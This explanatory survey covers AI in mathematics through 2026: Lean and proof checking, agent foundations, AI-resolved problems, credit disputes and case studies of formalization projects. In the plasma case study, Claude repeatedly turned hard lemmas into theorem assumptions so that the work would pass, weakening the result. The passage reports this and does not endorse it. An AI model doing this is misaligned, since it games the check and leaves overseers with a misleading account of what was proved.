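# AI assistance in mathematical work on agent foundations and learning theory

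## What are proof assistants, AI provers and agent foundations?

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checking every step mechanically. Examples include Rocq, Isabelle and Metamath, but most work with AI now uses Lean. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that computer code is correct, and mathematicians later adopted it. An AI prover is a language model, or a system built around one, that produces mathematical proofs. Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents' goals, beliefs, decisions and trust in one another. Because AI systems have become very good at proving theorems, people have started to ask how they could help with this research.

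### A theorem in Lean

Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of the official tutorial, contains a small theorem of logic that fits on three lines once its names are simplified:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h : p → q) (k : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun a : p =>
    k (h a)
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. The statement is that p implies r, given propositions p, q and r, a proof h that p implies q, and a proof k that q implies r. In Lean, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. In the second line, a is an assumed proof of p. Then `h a` is a proof of q, and `k (h a)` is the required proof of r. Lean would reject `k a` because k applies to proofs of q, and a is a proof of p.

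Lean accepts a proof only if it passes a final check by the kernel, a small program that, according to Lean's documentation, does nothing except check finished proofs.

Almost everyone writes long proofs using tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof, instead of writing them in this bare form. In the summer-school lecture *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, Stoskopf (2026) shows that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. On paper, one expands 0 ≤ (a − b)² to get 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, then divides by 2. The Lean proof is a single line that calls a tactic for inequalities with the hint that (a − b)² is never negative. The tactic and the AI that chose it may both have bugs, but the kernel still checks the resulting proof, so a faulty tactic should lead to a rejected proof and not a false theorem.

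An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, lists three that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. One makes any two equivalent propositions equal, one allows a choice of element from anything non-empty, and one governs the construction that treats related objects as the same. Users can also add their own axioms, including false ones. The chapter postulates a false statement and derives 2 = 5 from it in one more line. The kernel correctly accepts this proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. To guard against false axioms, readers can use a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

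Then there is `sorry`, a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof of anything at all. Lean issues a warning and carries on. This is a normal part of honest work: it lets people set out the skeleton of a long argument and fill the gaps later. SorryDB, a benchmark that Stoskopf describes, collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 projects. Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction*, from another tutorial, illustrates the placeholder with Fermat's Last Theorem, which in current Lean one can write like this:

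```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a * b * c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n

theorem fermat_holds : Fermat := sorry
```

Lean accepts both declarations, though nobody has proved anything here. Internally, `sorry` is an axiom, so the command that prints axioms exposes it even when it is in a distant lemma. The tick beside a theorem in the editor is a weaker check. Lean's reference manual warns that the tick appears even when a result the theorem depends on contains a `sorry`.

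The Fermat statement is short because somebody had already defined natural numbers and powers. Most mathematics needs much more groundwork, which is kept in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, 2026) gives the example of compact metric spaces, which require metrics, topology, compactness and the lemmas that link these before anyone can state a theorem about them in Lean. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) puts the library at 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, though software generated many of them. About 770 people had contributed, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. If Mathlib lacks a subject's basic notions, someone has to define them before formalizing the subject's theorems.

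### Defining, stating, proving

Mathematical work involves at least three tasks: choosing definitions, stating a theorem in terms of them, and proving it. They can be done centuries apart. The definitions used in Fermat's Last Theorem are ancient, the statement dates from the seventeenth century and takes one line of Lean, and the proof took until the 1990s. In August 2026, Rothgang still listed the formal version of that proof as in progress.

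The kernel checks only that a proof is valid. According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A formal statement is called faithful if it means what its author meant by the informal one, and no program certifies faithfulness the way the kernel certifies proofs. Rammal, whose project has teams of AI agents translate whole textbooks into Lean, counts a result as done only if the code compiles and also represents the textbook's claim. The first condition can be checked mechanically, but the second needs an expert or another language model acting as judge.

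A proof assistant doesn't check whether the theorem statement and the definitions express what the user meant, and both can go wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, Levine (2026) imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the user wanted. Bad definitions can do more damage. Suppose a researcher defines a "trustworthy agent" by a list of conditions without noticing that they contradict one another. No such agent can exist, so the kernel will accept a proof that every trustworthy agent keeps its promises and also a proof that every trustworthy agent breaks them.

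In practice the jobs affect each other, since a failed proof attempt is often the first sign of a bad statement. Some AI systems make use of this. Goedel-Architect, another of the systems in Stoskopf's lecture, breaks a theorem into lemmas, tries to prove them in parallel, and sorts the failures into lemmas that are too hard and lemmas that are wrong as stated, which it then rewrites. But the system is given the original theorem and the definitions in it.

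### Provers that write prose and provers that write Lean

Google DeepMind has built AI provers of both kinds, and Stoskopf compares their results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then spent up to three days on a problem and, with help from a separate geometry program, solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, so the kernel could check them. In 2025, a version of Gemini read the official problem statements without translation and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, within the contest's four and a half hours. It solved five of the six, enough for gold, but human graders had to check the proofs.

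Lean gives a model feedback on its proofs. The model proposes a step or a whole proof, Lean returns either the remaining goals or an error message, and the model tries again, for days if the computing budget allows. A wrong attempt wastes only computing time. Developers can also train the next model on the proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. A prose prover gets no such check, but it can work on any argument that people can put into words, including arguments whose basic concepts nobody has yet defined in Lean. This makes prose provers attractive for a young field with few formal definitions.

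A prover that writes Lean does not have to be a specialized model. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) tested five models on 488 competition-style problems, giving each model 32 attempts per problem. A model trained specially for Lean solved 237 problems, while a general model of the same size solved 62. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, solved 365 with no extra help. A prover can also combine prose and Lean. In Hilbert, a framework that Stoskopf describes, one model plans the argument in prose and another writes the Lean for each piece.

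### What agent foundations and learning theory study

One question in agent foundations is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved. An example is the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. Textbook probability doesn't help because it requires full confidence in everything that follows logically from what one already knows for certain, including the value of this digit. A perfect reasoner would know the digit, but any actual reasoner would run out of time before working it out, so one in ten seems a sensible probability for it to assign.

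Levine raises the problem for a program that must estimate what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available. One solution, logical induction, treats each statement as a stock and its probability as the price. The prices must prevent any trader who computes efficiently and risks only a limited sum from making unlimited profits. Researchers in the same part of the field also study when two programs that can read each other's code will cooperate. The answer depends on Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a system can prove about its own proofs.

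Learning theory is the mathematics of when and how fast a system that learns from data will succeed on new data. It is a large subject, and most of it has no particular connection to AI safety, but one of its central questions is important for safety: why do trained neural networks work on examples they have never seen? A large network has a vast number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly but make very different predictions on other data, and training finds one of them. Older explanations counted parameters, on the reasoning that a model with few of them has little freedom to fit the data by accident. But as Levine recounts, large networks can fit even labels that are pure noise, and a two-layer network needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Counting parameters therefore doesn't explain why large networks succeed on new data.

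Singular learning theory, one of the proposed replacements, measures how plentiful the nearly perfect parameter settings are. As the permitted error ε approaches zero, the volume of settings that meet it shrinks roughly like ε raised to a power λ, called the learning coefficient. For a well-behaved model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but it can be smaller when many settings compute the same function, as happens in neural networks. The expected error on new data after n examples is about λ/n, so the effective complexity of a network may be well below its parameter count. This theorem describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which averages over all settings according to how well they fit. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single setting to reduce its error, and whether the same geometry governs the result is an open problem.

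### Could such theory make AI safer?

The case for this work starts with failures that seem to come from missing mathematics. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right, not to get the coin, and nobody could have told from its training score. With a theory that predicted which of two equally good fits training would select, the researchers could have foreseen the problem. Other failures come from undefined concepts. Levine gives the example of a content recommender that is supposed to benefit its users. If "benefit" stays undefined and the engineers measure time on the platform, material that leaves people angry or addicted scores well. Similarly, anyone who wants to measure an AI system's goals will need a definition of a goal.

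The doubts are about how far the theorems apply to real AI systems, and Levine, who is recruiting for the field, is fairly frank about them. The classical account of a rational agent assumes unlimited computing power. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that if an agent copes well with a wide range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct a causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. But the theorem assumes that one already knows what the agent wants, and it does not show how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Without that assumption, the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. Singular learning theory does not guarantee that training selects the solution the designers intended. Levine also says that mathematics alone cannot settle what an AI ought to do.

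These doubts are about whether the definitions capture anything that matters in a real system, so a machine-checked proof, which shows only that a theorem is true, doesn't answer them. The definitions are far from settled. Anyone proving a theorem about agents has to choose between rival accounts of what an agent is, and Levine sets out two. In one, from economics, an agent maximizes expected utility. In the other, from neuroscience, an agent acts to make its preferred observations come true, and it seeks information for its own sake, whereas the economists' agent seeks information only as a means to other ends.

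The same thing happens in learning theory, though the mathematics there is better established. One of Levine's open problems concerns the plateaus where training stalls before improving again. Levine wants to know how λ changes from one plateau to the next, but the usual definition of λ fails there. It relies on a volume shrinking to zero, which doesn't happen at a plateau because some nearby settings are better than the plateau itself. Anyone working on the problem must find the right quantity before there is a conjecture to prove or refute.

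Many of the famous problems that AI has settled had precise statements, in terms everyone accepted, long before AI was applied to them. Agent foundations has some problems like that. But much of the work in the field is deciding what to prove, and it is not obvious how much an AI that is good at proving theorems can help with that.

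## What did AI achieve in mathematics between 2024 and 2026?

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal in a contest for school students. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Most of the progress came in the last six months of that period.

### Olympiad problems

In 2024, AlphaProof and its companion geometry program scored 28 out of 42 points on the six new problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. A language model first translated a large collection of problems into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a statement that a prover can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof searched for proofs and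 disproofs, and learned from each one that Lean accepted. During the contest it also generated variants of the problem it was working on and trained on those, which is one reason it needed up to three days.

A year later, a version of Gemini won gold with proofs in ordinary prose. Provers that write Lean also won medals that summer. According to Lean's project timeline, Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, won gold, and ByteDance's Seed Prover won silver.

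Unlike open problems, olympiad problems have known solutions, and their setters expect a gifted teenager to find one within hours.

### The unit distance problem

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, many of which take only a sentence or two to state. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. With the right scaling, a grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

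On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved this conjecture. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, dates the current run of results from that announcement, the first time a language model had resolved a fairly famous problem. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the conjecture as one of the central open problems of discrete geometry and named GPT-5.5 Pro as the model that solved it. In *On hope* (2026), he reported that some of his readers insisted AI had solved neither this problem nor any other important one.

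### September and October 2026

Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, complained that each time he sat down to write about AI, something enormous happened first. In early September it was the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which was still in progress in August. A week later it was the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions can break down after a smooth start. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

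An internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes solution when it was only days old. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of training to 28 August. By 21 September the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

OpenAI published the next batch on 6 October. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 papers, while Williams counts 706 significant results. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Only some had Lean proofs.

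One of the papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002 and which implies limits on how well many optimization problems can be approximated. One such problem is splitting the members of a social network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. No known method can feasibly find the best split for large networks, but a standard method always achieves at least about 88% of the maximum number of friendships between groups. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as finding the best split.

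This proof has a Lean certificate, but almost nobody understood it on the day after the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career, could not read the paper without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out its approach. She had to ask another OpenAI model what a central component was supposed to do, and the model pieced the answer together from passages throughout the paper. She found that the proof centers on a new and very strange error-correcting code, unlike those that researchers in the area normally use.

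Aaronson's list of favourites from the same release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It also includes an answer to a question he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 about building quantum operations. The answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and computes how strong each of n frequencies is in it. Direct calculation takes about n² steps. Since the 1960s programmers have used the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps. In that time nobody found a fundamentally faster method or proved that none exists.

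OpenAI's October release contained a method that takes about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, according to Aaronson, who said the number of 9's was approximate. With that exponent, the method saves less than a trillionth of the steps for a billion samples, ignoring constant factors. Aaronson expected no practical use for it soon. It matters because it broke a barrier many people had thought final. A companion paper did the same for multiplying whole numbers.

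### Matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen discovered how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on large matrices, because a large matrix can be cut into four blocks and treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks. Cutting up each block in the same way compounds the savings and reduces the total to about n^2.81 multiplications.

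This raised the question of how low the exponent can go. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries to write down. Decades of work brought the best known exponent down to just above 2.37, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

In October OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. According to Aaronson, it takes a completely different approach from the earlier record-holders. On 24 November OpenAI posted a 111-page preprint proving that no method can do better. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this ends the old hope of multiplying matrices almost as fast as one can write down their entries. The October paper covered the complex numbers, and the November one covers every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

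Within three weeks of the October method's appearance, Shpilka (2026) had written it up for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Faisal (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that Rafael Pass also published independent work on the method.

The exponent in the November result has a Lean proof, which outsiders have checked. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how the group rebuilt all 592 files of the proof using only Mathlib, then ran them through two checkers written in different programming languages, both of which accepted the proof. The preprint also has a second theorem, about how hard it is to tell whether a list contains a repeated item. OpenAI had formalized it only for a special kind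 of network, and the auditors wrote the Lean proof that links those networks to ordinary circuits.

### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 25 primes up to 100, and primes become rarer as numbers grow. A simple formula estimates how many there are up to any number x, and the Riemann hypothesis is in effect a claim about how accurate that estimate is.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the primes to the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. The sum makes sense when s is a complex number with real part above 1, and mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which is easy to show. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and Riemann thought it very probable that they all have real part 1/2. If so, the estimate for the number of primes up to x is never off by much more than √x.

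For a century and a half, nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the edges of that strip. An AI proof did so before November by showing that no zero is more than 3/8 from the central line, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis, along with a generalized version for a family of related functions.

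Alpöge released 17.4 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, had pointed out that people would still need to check the formal statement.

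Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Nobody can yet explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge himself called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are fairly sure a proof will need new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. The Lean code may well contain either, and mathematicians are now looking.

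### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. The permanent is the same expression with a plus sign, ad + bc. For larger matrices, both are sums of a huge number of products, each taking one entry from every row and column. Half of the products in the determinant have minus signs, which allows a shortcut that lets computers calculate determinants of large matrices easily. No comparable shortcut is known for the permanent.

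In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications whose length is polynomial in n computes the permanent of every n-by-n matrix. This conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and researchers have long seen it as a problem to tackle first.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives both bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any polynomial n^k, because n^k equals e^(k log n) and c(log n)^(4/3) outgrows k log n for every k. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes, so the number of steps required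 remains an open question.

Both proofs come with Lean versions. The proofs seem to use similar ideas, first compressing the computation and then applying diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, a research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack the closely related question of how large a determinant must be to express an n-by-n permanent. Mathematicians had proved that the determinant's size must grow at least like n². OpenAI's October release raised this lower bound to n³, and seven weeks later Anthropic's proof showed that no polynomial size is enough.

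Aaronson lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture that many people believed. He now puts it at 96% because of the VP ≠ VNP result.

### Old questions with exact statements

People had stated all of these problems precisely long before any AI worked on them. Riemann's question dates from 1859, Erdős's from 1946, and the matrix question from 1969. Mathlib even had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis ready:

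```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. Generations of mathematicians had already settled what complex numbers and the zeta function are, and had convinced themselves that the question was worth asking. The remaining task for Alpöge and Claude, though hard, was only to find the proof.

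AI can also invent concepts. The strange code in the Unique Games proof is a new mathematical object, and Moshkovitz thinks people have a lot to learn from it. But the conjecture determined what the code had to achieve, and a failed attempt would have left a gap in the proof. A researcher trying to define trust or agency has no such test. Aaronson made a similar distinction when he wrote that everyone in mathematics and theoretical computer science who cared about "crisply-stated problems" is now in the same boat as Moshkovitz.

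### Who gets the credit?

Mathematicians traditionally credit whoever first proves a theorem and explains the proof, but AI has made both conditions harder to apply.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were already working on their own Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI announced its solution. Critics accused the company of bullying them. The pair announced a stronger result on 20 November, but the Riemann hypothesis overshadowed it the same day. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers in the Navier–Stokes race were using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. Buckmaster held back one result because its Lean check wasn't finished.

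Priority for the Riemann hypothesis may also be in question. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians an unfinished 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford made the draft public hours after Alpöge released the Lean code, and mathematicians are still checking it.

Mathematicians have also not agreed on whose name goes on a paper. Faisal notes that the November preprint on matrix multiplication lists only "OpenAI" as its author. In the statement that Yates quotes, Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the Riemann proof himself, "working with Claude". The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves credit for people. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the minimum-weight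 network that connects a set of points. They signed the paper themselves but stated that AI had generated the main ideas "entirely" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September, days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September.

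The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They argue that mathematics aims at understanding, and that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for that. Famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until a student could learn it from a textbook. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems will rise without a matching rise in understanding. The medallists also worry about students, who learn by working on problems, and about rushed papers that fail to cite the work they build on.

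The results of the following weeks support part of this. The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof that nobody can read, and Moshkovitz struggled with the Unique Games paper much as the medallists predicted. But Shpilka's exposition of the matrix algorithm took three weeks, so people can sometimes digest an AI result quickly.

The best reply came from Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and a member of the independent group that advised OpenAI on its October release. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about age eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 differ by 7, 19, 37, 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18, 24, and these by 6 and 6. He found that nth powers always lead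 to a constant, n!, when differences are taken repeatedly. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he later understood the subject far better because he had discovered the pattern himself.

Gowers disagrees about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding largely in order to solve problems, so for them a solved problem is more than a proxy for understanding. Most are somewhere in between, and he doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession that its temperament is wrong.

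This is a good objection to the declaration's account of why people do mathematics, but it doesn't remove the worry about absorbing the results. Gowers himself suspects that most signatories care more about what the community understands together than about what each mathematician understands. Problem-solvers also need that shared understanding, at least while people still solve the problems.

*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) criticizes the declaration on other grounds. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no one person can entirely absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that universities have for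 decades rewarded people for the number of papers they publish. He finds it odd to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a smaller organization, took a harder line than the medallists and condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, but he considers the association's position untenable. He argues that anyone may solve open problems, and that nobody has explained why leaving them unsolved would serve the public. He also argues that a ban would be impossible to enforce once anyone with a subscription can use a model this capable.

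In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to draft recommendations on mathematics and AI. Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI* (2026) lists working groups on publishing, open-source tools, formalization and collaboration with AI companies. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) thinks that mathematicians spend too much time asking what will happen to mathematics. He wants them to shape its future themselves and, above all, to keep deciding which mathematics is worth doing.

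## How do mathematicians divide the work with AI?

Most of OpenAI's October results reportedly came from a single prompt. But mathematicians who have documented their own projects usually describe working with a model for days or weeks and doing part of the work themselves.

### From first attempt to finished proof

A model rarely gets a long Lean proof right the first time. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 post from Galois, a company that works on proving software correct, describes how Claude Code handles this. Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that can read and edit files and run programs on the user's computer. It writes a proof, runs Lean on it, uses the error messages to work out what might be wrong, and tries again. After several rounds the proof is often correct.

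Lean's strictness makes it tiring for people to use, but its error messages are detailed enough to guide a model's next attempt. If a model wrote `k a` in the three-line theorem about p, q and r, the message would show that k needs a proof of q, and the model could then use h to get one.

In a real project, the theorem a proof needs is often already in Mathlib, and models sometimes cite theorems that don't exist. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a search tool that finds theorems from plain-language descriptions. Other tools show it what remains to be proved at any line and let it try several tactics there at once.

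If a proof still fails, the agent can split it into lemmas, mark each one with `sorry`, and prove them separately. For long projects, Liu and colleagues have the agent begin with a blueprint, a list of the definitions and lemmas it will need and their dependencies. The agent revises the blueprint whenever a lemma turns out to be false or too large a step.

The agent can also request a proof in prose before it writes any Lean. One copy of Gemini drafts the proof and another looks for errors, for up to 20 rounds, until the draft passes three separate checks. Liu and colleagues tested how much this helps on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The agent solved four problems without prose proofs and eleven with them. It solved the twelfth after a separate agent took over the one lemma it kept failing to prove. That problem took 34 hours and had a budget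 of about $1,000, compared with about $50 for most of the others.

On one problem, five rounds of correcting a prose proof were enough, while ten fresh attempts without correction were not. This is only one problem, but it suggests that feedback matters, not just the number of attempts. In all these tests, the agent received the formal statements ready-made.

### Five tasks

Proving individual theorems is a small part of formalizing a theory. A Galois post lists five tasks: deciding which concepts and theorems the theory needs, expressing them in Lean, breaking large theorems into lemmas, proving the lemmas, and finding out why Lean rejected something. Its author tried specialized AI provers, which only prove the lemmas, and found they didn't really help.

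A problem with one task often means going back to another. The author once tried to prove that an operation was associative, meaning that (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c), but it wasn't, because of a data type chosen much earlier. The only fix was to change the type and rewrite the definitions and proofs that depended on it.

Claude Code worked on all five tasks. The author used it to formalize a 2009 paper they had co-written about the actions each thread of a parallel program may take. Claude wrote the plan and almost all of the Lean, and it successfully changed the data type on its second attempt. The author acted as a "project manager", telling it which stage to start next, checking the results and stepping in when it repeated itself without making progress. About halfway through the plan, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean.

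The author had to catch Claude's misunderstandings of the theory. These were rare, but they produced no error in Lean. Claude also wrote them into code comments and later relied on those comments, so each misunderstanding took a long time to undo. The author thinks these mistakes probably made the project take longer than it would have by hand.

Nobody timed the alternative, and such impressions can be badly wrong. Galois cites a study by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, in which programmers thought an AI agent had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025.

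### A plasma theorem in ten days

Ilin (2026) kept a much fuller record in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*. The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau equations describe a plasma, a gas of charged particles that collide with one another and generate electric and magnetic fields. Ilin wanted to know what a plasma looks like if it has stopped changing. Under certain assumptions, the particles' velocities follow the same bell-shaped distribution everywhere, the electric field is zero and the magnetic field is constant.

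Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote a proof of this in five exchanges on 28 February 2026. Ilin checked it by hand and found nothing to correct. Over the next ten days Claude Code turned it into 10,445 lines of Lean, none of which Ilin wrote. About half of the code is groundwork, because Mathlib lacked many of the basic notions needed even to state the theorem, including the operator that describes collisions.

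Claude sent many of the lemmas to Aristotle, the prover that won olympiad gold in 2025. Aristotle proved 111 of the 220 submissions, with a median time of nine minutes, and disproved 28. Ilin thinks the disproofs were arguably more valuable than the proofs because they exposed errors in the plan early.

Ilin sent Claude 229 prompts, not counting routine commands, and estimates that supervision took about 50 hours. He spent much of that time stopping Claude from changing the theorem. When a lemma was difficult, Claude tended to add it to the theorem's assumptions instead of proving it. Lean accepts this, since a theorem may assume anything, but each unnecessary assumption makes the theorem weaker. By 4 March there were 42 of them. Ilin complained that Claude kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven" and told it to use `sorry` instead, which leaves a visible gap. The final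 theorem has 12 assumptions, all with a clear physical meaning. A Mathlib maintainer still found a mistake in the statement that Ilin and Claude had both missed.

The computing would have cost about $6,300 at Anthropic's pay-per-use prices. Ilin paid $200 for a monthly subscription and used Aristotle and Gemini for free. Most of the $6,300 is for the text Claude read, which was 254 times as much as it wrote because it had to keep rereading the project and Mathlib.

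These records show what one person did with AI's help, but not how long the same theorem would have taken without it. The closest comparison among the projects Ilin surveys is a number theory result that a team of 15 formalized without AI, in 20,000 lines of Isabelle. That was a different theorem in a different proof assistant, and students wrote much of the code, so it gives no reliable estimate of the time saved. The person who spent the 50 hours also understood the proof well enough to see when Claude was weakening it.

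### When should the machine change the statement?

Liu and colleagues also tried their agent on research mathematics, specifically the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities. These bound a quantity in a high-dimensional space using information about its projections. In a simple case, the square of a solid object's volume is at most the product of the areas of the three shadows it casts along perpendicular directions. For a cube of side 2, both quantities equal 64.

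One of the team had written a preprint on these inequalities in November 2025. He, a Lean expert and the agent produced more than 8,000 lines, working on and off for less than two weeks. The two people wrote hints and edited the blueprint. The agent introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own.

The agent also corrected false statements. One lemma covered the case of a zero-dimensional space, where the inequality holds only if a number β is zero. The agent noticed this and added β = 0 as an assumption. Liu and colleagues present this ability to correct statements as an advantage over earlier provers, which could only try to prove a statement or its negation.

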